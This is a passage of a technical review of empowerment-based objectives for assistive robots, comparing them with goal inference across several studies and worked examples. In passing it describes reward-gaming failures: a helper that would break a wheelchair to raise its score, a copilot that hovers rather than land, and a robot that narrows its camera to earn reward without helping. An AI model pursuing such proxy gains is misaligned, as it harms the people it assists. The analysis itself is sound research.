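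When the robot was far from the person, its actions didn't affect their empowerment, so it had no reason to come back. Transfer empowerment deals with this by rewarding the robot for being where the person can affect it. The person might affect it directly, for instance by triggering its safety shutdown by approaching, or the robot might watch the person and respond. The response has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be useful. A robot that always turned left when someone raised a hand would increase its score, and that person could learn to use the gesture as a command. Salge and Polani prefer this to rewarding the robot for its influence over the person, which could give it an incentive to take control away from them.

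They don't have a settled way to weigh the three quantities. If human empowerment always came first, the others would hardly ever matter, since some action nearly always raises it slightly. A weighted sum avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights, and it can produce behaviour that Asimov's laws forbid. In a dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion that used a weighted sum escaped danger first and let the player take a minor injury, then came back and dealt with both enemies. That was probably a good trade for the player, provided the companion had correctly predicted that the injury would be minor.

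Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment over a long enough horizon would be sufficient by itself, because people can do more later if the robot keeps working and responds to them. This is plausible, but empowerment is hardest to compute over long horizons. The laser and transfer results come from simple simulations in which the robot already had a model of the person's possible actions.

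### Counting the states another agent can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, wanted an objective that a helper could estimate just by watching. They call it *choice*. The agent that receives the help, the leader, follows its own policy, and the helper tries to keep the leader's future states varied. They define choice in three ways:

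- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader has any chance of being in after $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, $H(S_n \mid s)$, so it also depends on how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice looks one step ahead and assumes that different actions lead to different states, which reduces it to the entropy of the leader's next action.

When the state includes both agents' positions, the entropy is conditional on the helper's actions, so the helper can't earn reward by moving unpredictably.

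To compare this with empowerment, replace the best possible pattern of actions in the empowerment formula with the leader's actual policy. The result is

$$H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n, s)$$

The first term is entropic choice. The second is the variation in outcomes that the leader's actions don't account for, and choice leaves it out. In a deterministic world that term is zero and nothing is lost. With the unreliable wheelchair, and a woman who steers left and right equally often, the measures come apart:

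| How often the chair goes the wrong way | Reachable rooms | Entropic choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% of the time | 2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 50% of the time | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A helper rewarded for entropic choice would therefore have no reason to repair the chair. If she steered left nine times out of ten, the helper would even have a reason to break the chair, because a chair that moved at random would raise entropic choice from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

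Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated environments with simulated leaders. The simplest was a small grid. In one version, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it had a long horizon and gave enough weight to future rewards. In another version, the apple was at the end of a dead end and the leader needed no help. A helper with a short horizon and a high weight on future rewards stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had few choices inside. A helper with a long horizon stayed out of the way.

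They also ran Du and colleagues' empowerment method on the grid at every horizon from 1 to 12. The helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the dead end clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's approximation, which includes some of the helper's own empowerment, caused the failures.

The second environment was a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper's reward was the leader's immediate choice. The leader collected about as much as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward, and far more than with a helper that moved randomly or only explored. In the third environment, a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. Pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were trained on the leader's choice than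 when they were trained on its reward, possibly because that reward changed mainly when the leader was caught, while choice gave the helpers feedback at every step.

These are good results for such a simple objective. But in the foraging and tag games, the researchers calculated the leader's immediate choice directly from its policy, so those experiments didn't test whether a helper could estimate it by watching. Immediate choice is also an odd measure of help because it is highest when the leader is equally likely to take any action and low when one action is clearly right. For example, a person reaching for the mug she has just spotted and wants has very little immediate choice.

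### The argument that influence is help

The case for rewarding an assistive robot with the person's empowerment goes roughly as follows:

1. The robot doesn't know what the person's goal is.
2. Whatever it is, attaining it means bringing about some future state or course of events.
3. Raising the person's empowerment gives her more influence over future states.
4. A person with more influence over future states is better able to reach her goal, whatever it is.
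5. Making her better able to reach her goal helps her.

So a robot can help a person by raising her empowerment, without learning her goal. Du and colleagues give essentially this reasoning. They trained what they believe was the first empowerment-based assistant to work with real users.

The fourth premise is the weak one. It is safe when the robot only adds options, as with the bedroom doors, because she can still reach every room she could reach before. But a robot often has to remove some of her options to create others, and the number of bits doesn't show whether it kept the ones she needs.

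Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a theorem by Turner and others in support of a similar step. Roughly, if one action leads to a set of possible futures and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first, the second action is better for most reward functions. This is a reason to keep options open when you know nothing about someone's goals. But "most reward functions" includes many that no person has ever had. People care a lot about a few things, like whether they can get to the toilet, and not at all about most differences between states of the world.

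Klyubin and colleagues recognised this from the start. They point out that if a creature in total darkness can produce a flash that it can see, empowerment favours keeping that ability whether or not the flash is useful. That may be acceptable in a theory of how senses evolve, but it is a serious problem in a robot that has to choose between giving someone influence they have no use for and giving them something they want. *Goal Revelation* constructs cases in which the arrangement with the highest empowerment leaves the person unable to attain any of their possible goals.

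## Training a robot to raise empowerment, and the cost in speed

Du and colleagues trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment and, in one of their two experiments, compared them with assistants that inferred the person's goal. Their reward has two parts:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers what the assistant should do whatever the person wants, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, weighted by $c_{\text{emp}}$. Suppose a collision reduces the reward by 1, the weight is 0.1, and opening a door adds 1 bit to the estimate. The open door then adds 0.1 to the reward at each step. Ignoring discounting, the assistant would accept a collision to open the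 door if the door then stayed open for more than ten steps.

The robot learns by trial and error which of its actions bring more reward. It has no model of the person's goal, and treats her movements as part of how the world changes.

### Variance as a proxy

On a small grid, a computer can estimate empowerment by simulating many sequences of moves and counting the different end states. Counting doesn't work for a spacecraft or a robot arm, which moves continuously, because almost every simulated run ends in a slightly different state. Better approximations existed, but they were too slow for an assistant that had to learn while a person was using it.

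Du and colleagues therefore used a proxy for empowerment. The computer simulates several sequences of random actions from the current state and takes the variance of the end states. They compared the proxy with known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum. Both were highest with the pendulum upright and low when it had too little energy to swing over the top.

However, variance measures how far apart the end states are, while empowerment depends on how many of them a person can choose between. Suppose a wheelchair user can end up in just two places, 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right. If the random runs split evenly between them, the variance is 100, but she has only 1 bit of empowerment. In another position, she can reach ten spots, evenly spaced from 1 metre left to 1 metre right. There, the variance is about 0.4 and her empowerment is 3.3 bits. A robot rewarded for variance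 would strongly prefer the first position. That might suit someone who wants to leave the room, but not someone at a desk who needs the ten things within her reach.

Like entropic choice, variance counts randomness as control, so a chair that ignores her and picks a side at random scores as well as one that obeys her. The proxy is therefore reasonable only if noise is small and about the same everywhere, as its inventors acknowledge. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of a wheelchair robot choosing where its occupant should cross the street. The proxy would score jaywalking higher than using the pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking can end in many different ways, while using the crossing almost always ends on the other side.

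The published algorithm has another oddity in that it pools all the coordinates of the end states into one list before taking the variance. Taken literally, this gives a variance of 25 to a set of runs that all end at (0, 10), even though the empowerment is 0 because there is only one end state.

### The person hemmed in by blocks

In the first experiment, a simulated person on a grid headed straight for a goal square, but blocks too heavy for her to move stood in the way. The robot could shift a block to a neighbouring free square. In one version the person started in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other in the centre with a block on each of her four sides. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each version with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if she hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

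The empowerment robot simulated 1,000 sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. The goal-inference robots kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after each of the human's moves. One of them treated every square as a candidate. Others had only two candidates, which included the true goal for some robots but not for others. An "oracle" robot that knew the goal showed roughly the best possible result.

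| Robot | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
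| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

The fairest way to measure the delay is to compare the robots that never failed. When goal inference had two candidate goals, including the true one, it got the person out of the centre and to her goal in 2.57 steps. With the empowerment robot she needed 4.8, or 87% more. In the corner the difference was only 20%. You would expect some delay from a robot that gives the person room to move without favouring the side her goal is on. The robot using the proxy was slower still, and in one corner trial it left a block on the goal.

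The goal-inference robots failed by doing the same thing much more often. When a robot was wrong or unsure about the goal, it sometimes put a block on the true one. The person walked up to the block and waited. Because she had stopped moving, the robot learned nothing more about her goal, and they stayed stuck until time ran out.

This weakness of goal inference is real, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. Someone who walks up to a block and stops is giving strong evidence that she wants what is under it, and a robot with a better model of people could use that evidence. A better model wouldn't help if "under the block" were missing from the robot's list of possible goals, because the robot couldn't represent it as a goal. The robot would then need another reason to move the block, and empowerment gives it one.

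### An average that leaves out the failures

The step counts in the table are averages over successful trials only. In the centre, goal inference with every square as a candidate averaged 2.27 steps, the fewest of any method except the oracle, but this average excludes the half of its trials that failed. The version with the right short list averaged more steps but succeeded twice as often, so the two averages cover different trials.

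A simple correction is to count each failure as if it had taken the full time allowed. With a success rate $p$, a mean of $m$ steps when successful and a limit of $L$ steps, the average becomes

$$p\,m + (1-p)\,L$$

If each failed trial counts as 1000 steps, goal inference in the centre averages $0.5 \times 2.27 + 0.5 \times 1000 \approx 501$ steps, while empowerment still averages 4.8. The same correction raises the proxy's average in the corner from 8.79 to 18.7, because one of its 100 trials failed.

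The average of 501 steps depends almost entirely on the 1,000-step limit; with a limit of 100 steps, it would be 51. But the ranking hardly depends on the limit. With a limit of $L$ steps, the two methods are equal when $0.5 \times 2.27 + 0.5L = 4.8$, which gives $L \approx 7.3$. So the empowerment robot is faster on average if being stuck counts as eight steps or more. Averaging only the successful trials would favor the other robot, even though it left the person stuck half the time.

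### A copilot for a spacecraft

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The copilot earned a reward for landing in the right place, plus 0.001 times the variance proxy, which it calculated from ten random simulated flights at each state. Using a method Reddy, Dragan and Levine published in 2018, the copilot changed the player's input only if it scored that input lower than its own best action by more than a set margin.

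The copilot couldn't observe the flags, but it was rewarded for landing between them and had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. A player who keeps pushing right probably wants to land further right, so the copilot could learn to roughly infer the goal from the inputs. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper pointed out that this already combines help toward a goal with help that ignores the goal. The experiment therefore compares this copilot with and without the empowerment bonus. It doesn't show that empowerment works better than goal inference for this task.

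Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tried both copilots with simulated pilots. They trained a good pilot that knew where the flags were, which landed successfully 58.2% of the time by itself, and then impaired it in four ways:

| Simulated pilot | Landings alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
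| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that took wrong actions. Without it, that pilot did worse with the copilot than alone. The bonus made no real difference for the pilot that repeated itself. The pilot that does nothing landed more often with the bonus, but a pilot that never acts has no influence for the copilot to raise. Its extra landings came from a copilot that was better at flying by itself, so more landings don't always mean that the copilot raised the pilot's influence.

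The twenty people in the user study practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the copilot that had the bonus and 17% with the one that didn't, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The bonus seems to have worked by making the craft steadier. The craft descended more slowly and was easier to steer to the flags, whereas the copilot without the bonus sometimes swung it away from where the player was steering or let it descend too fast. Nobody had programmed the copilot to stabilise the craft, but a tumbling craft can't reach many places, so rewarding the ability to reach many places discourages tumbling.

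That result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about *human* empowerment. The simulated flights applied random actions to a craft that the player and the copilot both control, so the bonus measured where the craft could go, not how much of that the player controlled. A copilot that ignored the player completely would have received the same bonus in the same positions. Another reviewer noted that in both experiments, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. Neither experiment tested a case in which being able to reach more states does not improve that chance.

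### What the players reported

Players' sense of control improved less clearly than their landings did. Their rating of whether they had enough control rose from 3.6 to 4.7 out of 7, with a p-value of 0.025, which most researchers would call significant on its own. But the questionnaire had seven such questions, and asking more questions makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. Du and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of questions, and got 0.175.

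After correction, only the difference in whether the copilot made parts of the task easier was still significant (p = 0.007). The other answers all leaned the same way. Players were less inclined to say that this copilot overrode useful commands (4.5 against 5.35) or helped too much (3.15 against 3.95). The correction is strict and twenty people is a small sample, so there may well have been a real gain in control that the study couldn't confirm. In their comments, players tended to say that they gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters.

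Players also answered two questions about which copilot they preferred and which they had been more successful with. The combined average was 4.9, where 4 is neutral, with a spread of 2. The most common answer was 7, the strongest preference for the copilot with the bonus, so a fair number of players must have answered well below the average. If the spread is a standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval runs from just under 4 to about 5.8, which is surprisingly weak support for a copilot that had roughly doubled the success rate.

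### Why the copilot hovered

A small calculation shows why the copilot hovered when the bonus was too large. Suppose landing earns 100 points and ends the game, the variance while hovering is 50, and the discount factor is 0.99. (These numbers are made up for the example.) A copilot that hovers receives $50\,c_{\text{emp}}$ at every step. Over a long game, the discounted total is about

$$\frac{50\,c_{\text{emp}}}{1 - 0.99} = 5000\,c_{\text{emp}}$$

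The copilot should land if the weight is below 0.02 and stay in the air if it is above. Hovering is worth 5 points at a weight of 0.001 and 500 points at 0.1. The game penalises running out of time, but at this discount factor a penalty 1,000 steps away shrinks to less than one ten-thousandth of its value, so it hardly affects the decision.

A more accurate estimate of empowerment wouldn't fix this, because a craft on the ground really can't go anywhere, and most random flights near the ground end in nearly the same place. Landing reduces the player's options, but the player wants to land. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by using simulated pilots to search for a good weight between 0.00001 and 10, which required knowing what counted as success. A designer who doesn't know the user's goals can't tune the weight for them this way, which is a serious limitation for a method meant for that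 situation.

### Combining empowerment with goal inference

When the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster, but empowerment was more reliable when the list was long or wrong. Du and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid. In the grid, a hybrid robot might infer the person's goal and help with it, then switch to raising empowerment if she got stuck, which would move the block off her goal. By the same arithmetic as before, this robot would be faster than pure empowerment in the centre if it resolved the stuck cases within about seven steps on average, counted from the start of the trial. It would need a way to tell whether she was stuck or just resting.

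The closest later system is the household helper that Puig, Shu and colleagues describe in *NOPA* (2023). It doesn't calculate empowerment, but it moves gradually from help that suits many goals to help with one. The helper keeps 20 guesses about the person's goal and predicts what she would do under each. Leaving out a penalty for disturbing the house, and with the weights the researchers used, it scores each small job as

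$$p \times (\text{steps saved}) - (\text{steps the helper needs})$$

where $p$ is the share of guesses in which the job is useful. Say the person is collecting plates and is equally likely to want them on the kitchen table or the coffee table. Either way, the helper could save her 10 steps by spending 5. Putting a plate on the kitchen table scores $0.5 \times 10 - 5 = 0$. Handing her the plate is useful in both cases and scores $10 - 5 = 5$, so the helper hands it over and lets her decide where it goes.

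In simulated apartments, this helper sped up a simulated person more than any alternative except one that knew the goal. It also did well with ten human players. An alternative that Puig and colleagues call "empowerment" gave only a small speedup, and they conclude that effective help requires inferring the goal. They are probably right about their tasks, in which the person wanted one of about 660 specific arrangements of objects and the score was how much sooner she finished. But their "empowerment" robot drew 20 goals at random and did the job that came up most often among them, without measuring the person's influence over anything. The human players didn't try this robot.

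*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) combines empowerment with a goal that is easier to specify, because it is the robot's own. The robot has to cross a space where five simulated people are also walking. Its reward is

$$(1-\beta)\,I + \beta\,R_e$$

where $I$ is an estimate of the people's empowerment one step ahead, $R_e$ rewards the robot for reaching its destination without hitting or crowding anyone, and $\beta$ is 0.25. People needed 9.1 seconds on average to get where they were going, compared with 10.7 seconds around a strong competing robot that had learned that people would step aside for it. The robot itself took 10.9 seconds instead of 10.6. So empowerment can save time as well as cost it, depending on whose time you count. Thirty people who steered one of the walkers in a simulator also rated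 this robot as more social than the alternatives. These people were bystanders, however, and keeping out of someone's way is easier than helping them.

### Harder tests, and physical robots

The original grid results have not held up well on larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) repeated the task with more blocks. With two blocks, the older empowerment method did about as well as the paper's new one and learned faster. With five, seven and ten blocks, the older method did worse than a robot that moved at random. It also failed in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes. In the most cramped kitchen, its average score was 5.1, against 69.3 for random actions.

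The older method estimates the spread of possible futures from random simulated runs, and these settings have far too many futures for that to work well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the estimate than against empowerment as an aim, and the goal-inference robot from the original experiment also failed on the harder grids. The people were simulated, and the comparison comes from researchers proposing a replacement, but the older method scored so far below random that the result is hard to dismiss.

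*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect estimate. Shuffling the letters on a keyboard makes typing much harder, but each key still produces exactly one letter, so the typist has as much influence over the text as before. An assistant that maximises influence has no reason to prefer the normal layout. To address this, the paper's method also rewards an interface when people's commands become more consistent, on the assumption that confused people press buttons more or less at random. After less than 30 minutes of training, twelve people using a scrambled mouse had an interface that reached their targets faster than a random one. The paper's first author, an expert user, also used the method to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures.

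None of these experiments used a physical robot to raise a person's empowerment. Salge and Polani's robot that followed a person was physical, but it was maintaining its own empowerment. Later work has also been in software. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to fill in predictable text and leave the design decisions to the programmer.

Du and colleagues suggest a drone or a joystick-controlled arm as a next step. Either would be a much harder test than the game. Their copilot practised for 500 games before it assisted a person, and most of its early landings were presumably crashes. It also needed a simulator that could be reset to the same state ten times to try something different each time. A real arm holding a mug of hot tea can't be reset like that, so its designer would have to build a simulator of the kitchen, the arm and the tea accurate enough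 to predict what each push on the joystick might lead to.

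## Measuring influence from how the human actually acts

A robot that can't reset a kitchen to try out random actions can still record what the person does and what happens afterwards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* turns such recordings into a reward. It uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the person's actions and future states under the behaviour they actually show:

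$$I(a^h_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)$$

Here $a^h_t$ is what the person does now, and $s^+$ is the state after a random number of further steps. Each step is the last with probability $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, $s^+$ is about ten steps ahead on average. The robot's objective is the discounted sum of this quantity over time, which rewards it for clearing a path that the person won't use until later.

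### Dropping the maximum

Ordinary empowerment is a maximum over all patterns of action, while effective empowerment uses the person's actual pattern. Suppose a woman in a power wheelchair can go to two rooms, steers left nine times out of ten and always gets where she steers. Her empowerment is 1 bit, but her effective empowerment is only 0.47 bits. If the chair ignores her and picks a room at random, both measures are 0. So a robot rewarded for effective empowerment has no reason to make the chair ignore her, unlike one rewarded for entropic choice.

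Using her actual behaviour also directs the robot's help toward things she does. Suppose the robot can unblock either the kitchen or a corridor with four storerooms that she never visits. Ordinary empowerment favours the corridor, while effective empowerment favours the kitchen if she sometimes goes there. But an option she never uses has no value under this measure, even if it is a fire exit. If the kitchen door has always been shut, the recordings contain no evidence that she would go through it, so the robot has to open it to find out.

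*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticises ordinary empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals. Effective empowerment partly accounts for limited rationality, because it is measured from people's actual behaviour, which includes their mistakes. It still ignores whether they attain their goals.

People with predictable habits also score low, because the measure counts their choices only to the extent that the robot can't predict them. If the woman has tea every morning and always pushes the joystick left to get it, her effective empowerment over the arm is 0 at that moment, however well the arm works.

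*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain peak with many trails leading down. The hiker has high "potential" empowerment, the paper's name for the maximum, but has high effective empowerment only if they actually go down different trails on different occasions.

### Learning the reward from recordings

The method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It trains three neural networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers:

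- $\phi(s, a^r, a^h)$ describes the present state, the robot's action and the person's action.
- $\phi'(s, a^r)$ describes the same moment without the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ describes a later state.

Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well a moment and a later state go together. Training uses a *contrastive loss*. The computer takes a batch of recorded moments, each with a state that really came later, and shuffles them. The networks then have to match every moment to its own later state. For moment $i$ in a batch of $N$, with description $x_i$ and later states $y_1,\dots,y_N$, training raises

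$$\log \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i \cdot y_j}}$$

as well as the same expression with the roles of moments and later states swapped. Before training, with four pairs in a batch, the networks can do no better than a one-in-four guess.

After enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is after that moment than it is in general. The robot's reward is the score that uses the person's action minus the score that leaves it out. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect what the robot learns to do, this comes to

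$$(\phi - \phi') \cdot \psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^r, a^h)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^r)}$$

Suppose the woman steers left and right equally often and the chair always goes the way she steers. The probability that she ends up in the left room is 1 given a push to the left and 0.5 without knowledge of the push, so the reward is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. If the chair goes the wrong way 10% of the time, the reward is 0.85 bits when it goes the way she steers and −2.32 bits when it doesn't. The average is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information. If a box blocks both doors, she stays put whichever way she steers, and the reward is 0.

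A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to collect this reward, while the networks keep learning from new recordings. In tests on a small grid, a robot that maximised only the next step's reward did far worse than one that planned ahead. Leaving the robot's own action out of the networks slowed learning, especially with many obstacles.

ESR doesn't need a list of goals, a model of the person or simulated random actions. But it must observe what the person does, which is easy when they push a joystick and harder when they are cooking across the room. It still learns by trial and error alongside the person, so the mug of hot tea remains a problem. The paper describes another risk if the robot can restrict what it observes. For instance, the robot could keep its camera on the few things the person controls and earn more reward without helping.

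### Average distance and largest distance

The paper also describes effective empowerment, not quite accurately, as the size of the set of futures the person can bring about. Each possible action leads to a distribution over future states, and averaging these distributions, weighted by how often the person takes each action, gives an overall distribution. A remark in the paper equates mutual information with the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the overall distribution and any individual one.

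In general, mutual information is the *average* of these distances:

$$I(a^h; s^+ \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi_h(a \mid s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s^+ \mid s, a)\,\|\,P(s^+ \mid s)\big)$$

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives this formula and shows that the average equals the largest distance when the actions follow the pattern that maximises mutual information. Effective empowerment drops the assumption that actions follow this pattern.

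For the woman who steers the reliable wheelchair left nine times out of ten, the distance is 0.15 bits for left and 3.32 bits for right. Her effective empowerment is the average of these distances, weighted by how often she steers each way, which is 0.47 bits. Using the remark would give 3.32 bits, although two actions can convey at most 1 bit. If she steered each way half the time, both distances would be 1 bit and the remark would be correct.

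The experiments don't depend on the remark, because the reward estimates the average, but the remark matters for understanding what the robot is doing. Effective empowerment can rise just because the human starts using both rooms equally often, even though no new futures have become available to her. If the robot unblocks a door she never uses, it makes new futures available but doesn't raise effective empowerment.

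### A lower bound on average reward

The paper proves what it believes is the first formal link between empowerment and the reward a person gets:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum of effective empowerment. $J$ is the person's reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks good actions, with the probability of an action growing exponentially with $\beta$ times its expected reward. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

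- All ways of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states are equally likely.
- The person and robot can reach every state, which rules out many mistakes that nobody can undo.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

In rough outline, the proof first shows that over a very long horizon, an action gives no more information about the future than about the person's goal. If the person is noisily rational, their actions reveal much about their goal only when some actions bring them noticeably more reward than others. So high effective empowerment requires that the person's choices affect their reward, which gives a lower bound on $J$.

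In that limit, though, a single push no longer affects the eventual outcome, and predicts it only because it reveals what the person wants. More generally, mutual information computed from ordinary behaviour can't distinguish causing an outcome from predicting it. Suppose the joystick's cable has come loose. The woman pushes left because she wants tea, then gives up and asks her sister to bring it. The push predicts the tea but didn't cause it to arrive. Ordinary empowerment avoids this problem because it treats her actions as chosen independently of her goal.

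Even when every assumption holds, a designer can't use a lower bound alone to determine which of two robots is better. Suppose $\beta = e$, so that $J$ is at least $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. One robot achieves $\mathcal{E} = 0.04$ and another 0.09, which guarantees average rewards of at least 0.2 and 0.3. The person's actual average reward could still be 0.6 with the first robot and 0.3 with the second. The bound also gets weaker for more rational people. With $\beta = 10e$, the same scores guarantee only 0.02 and 0.03. Because $J$ is an average over all reward functions, it may also be high even if this particular woman can't get the one thing she wants.

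Ji and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, prove a newer bound that doesn't need a long horizon. It covers a single agent that learns a set of skills, then finds out what earns reward and picks the best skill. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between its skills and future states, measured in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

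They stress that this isn't a ranking either, and compare a position with two reliable destinations to one with three less reliable ones. In a similar case, suppose the woman can always reach either of two rooms from one spot. From another spot, she can steer for any of three rooms, but she ends up in each of the other two 10% of the time. Her empowerment is 1 bit in the two-room spot and 0.66 bits in the three-room spot. Now suppose each room's value is drawn at random from the same bell curve, and she always steers for the best one. On average, the room she ends up in is better than a typical room by 0.56 standard deviations from the two-room spot and by 0.59 from the three-room spot. A robot maximising empowerment would therefore choose the two-room spot, which is slightly worse for her.

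The gap can be much larger. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment in a continuous world can grow without limit while the benefit shrinks to almost nothing, as long as nearby states are worth about the same. A very precise arm might let the woman place a mug at any of 1,000 distinguishable points within a square centimetre, which gives her about 10 bits of empowerment over something she probably doesn't care about. They prove a similar result for people who value some states much more than others. A lamp with 1,000 colours would also give her about 10 bits, while opening the only door to the bathroom would give her 1 bit.

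These results make the original theorem much less reassuring, because the theorem shows that empowerment and reward are connected on average when nobody's goals are special, but a robot works for a person whose goals are special.

### Tests with simulated people

The experiments support ESR better than the theorem does. On the block-moving grid, the older variance-based method did about as well as ESR with two blocks, but ESR earned significantly more reward with five, seven and ten. A method that inferred the person's reward failed on all but the easiest version.

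In Overcooked, the robot learned from images of the kitchen, and the simulated cook had learned by imitation. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR came first in all three kitchens. Its lead over reward inference was very large in Cramped Room because reward inference did much worse than random actions there. In the other two kitchens, reward inference did about as well as random. Random actions are therefore the more informative comparison, and ESR beat them by 32%, 21% and 40%, a real but modest improvement for a trained assistant. These results are not good evidence that measuring influence generally works better than inferring goals, because the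 reward-inference method was a weak competitor.

In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then add another to the same pot. Finishing a second pot that was nearly full might have been quicker, but the assistant was rewarded for making the cook's action matter, so it used the pot the cook had chosen.

The paper acknowledges that none of its work involved real people, who might behave differently. Its reward accounts for only one person's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows how a trained assistant can leave a bystander with the same future whatever the bystander does.

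### An interface learned from real users

Reddy and colleagues did work with people, using a related measure. Their interface has to learn what a person's commands mean, such as gestures or eye movements, when nobody can tell it the right answers. It scores a mapping from commands to actions by

$$I(x;\,(s, s')) = I(s;x) + I(x;s' \mid s)$$

where $x$ is the command, $s$ is the state before it and $s'$ is the state after it. The term $I(x;s' \mid s)$ is one-step effective empowerment, which is the same for a shuffled keyboard as for a normal one if people press the keys as before. (Mutual information never changes when outcomes swap labels one for one, which is also why it can't stand in for the ability to attain goals.) The other term, $I(s;x)$, is the reward for consistency that Reddy and colleagues add, and it is high when people respond consistently to what they see.

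But adding the terms partly defeats the purpose. In terms of entropy, the sum is

$$[H(x) - H(x \mid s)] + [H(x \mid s) - H(x \mid s, s')] = H(x) - H(x \mid s, s')$$

and $H(x \mid s)$, the inconsistency that the extra term was meant to penalise, cancels out. Suppose a screen shows which of four equally common letters to type next. A practised typist always presses the right key, so $I(s;x)$ is 2 bits and $I(x;s' \mid s)$ is 0. A confused typist with a shuffled keyboard presses keys at random, so $I(s;x)$ is 0 and $I(x;s' \mid s)$ is 2 bits. Both keyboards score 2 bits in total. One-step influence by itself would even favour the confused typist.

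The score can still separate good interfaces from bad ones in practice. In the user study with the scrambled mouse, people who lost track of how far the computer had rotated the mouse's direction sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen. Pushing against the edge presumably didn't move the cursor, which would lower the score. The estimate may also favour commands whose effects are easy to learn, because the computer calculates it by briefly training a small neural network on limited data.

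Each participant used one angle for ten rounds. The computer then calculated the score and chose the next angle, for up to 30 angles. Scores and performance had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The angle usually settled near 0 degrees, which is a normal mouse, or near 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. Participants said angles near 180 were fairly easy to get used to and angles near 90 were the hardest. Reversed movement may be fine for a cursor, but a wheelchair user would probably not accept a chair that always goes the opposite way.

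Participants agreed much more strongly that the system improved over time with the learned interface (5.83 out of 7) than with random ones (3.33). They also felt more in control with the learned interface (4.92 versus 4.08), but this difference was not significant. Random rotations are a weak baseline, and the participants had an average age of 27, so the study provides little evidence about people who have no familiar way of controlling a device.

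### How far ahead to measure

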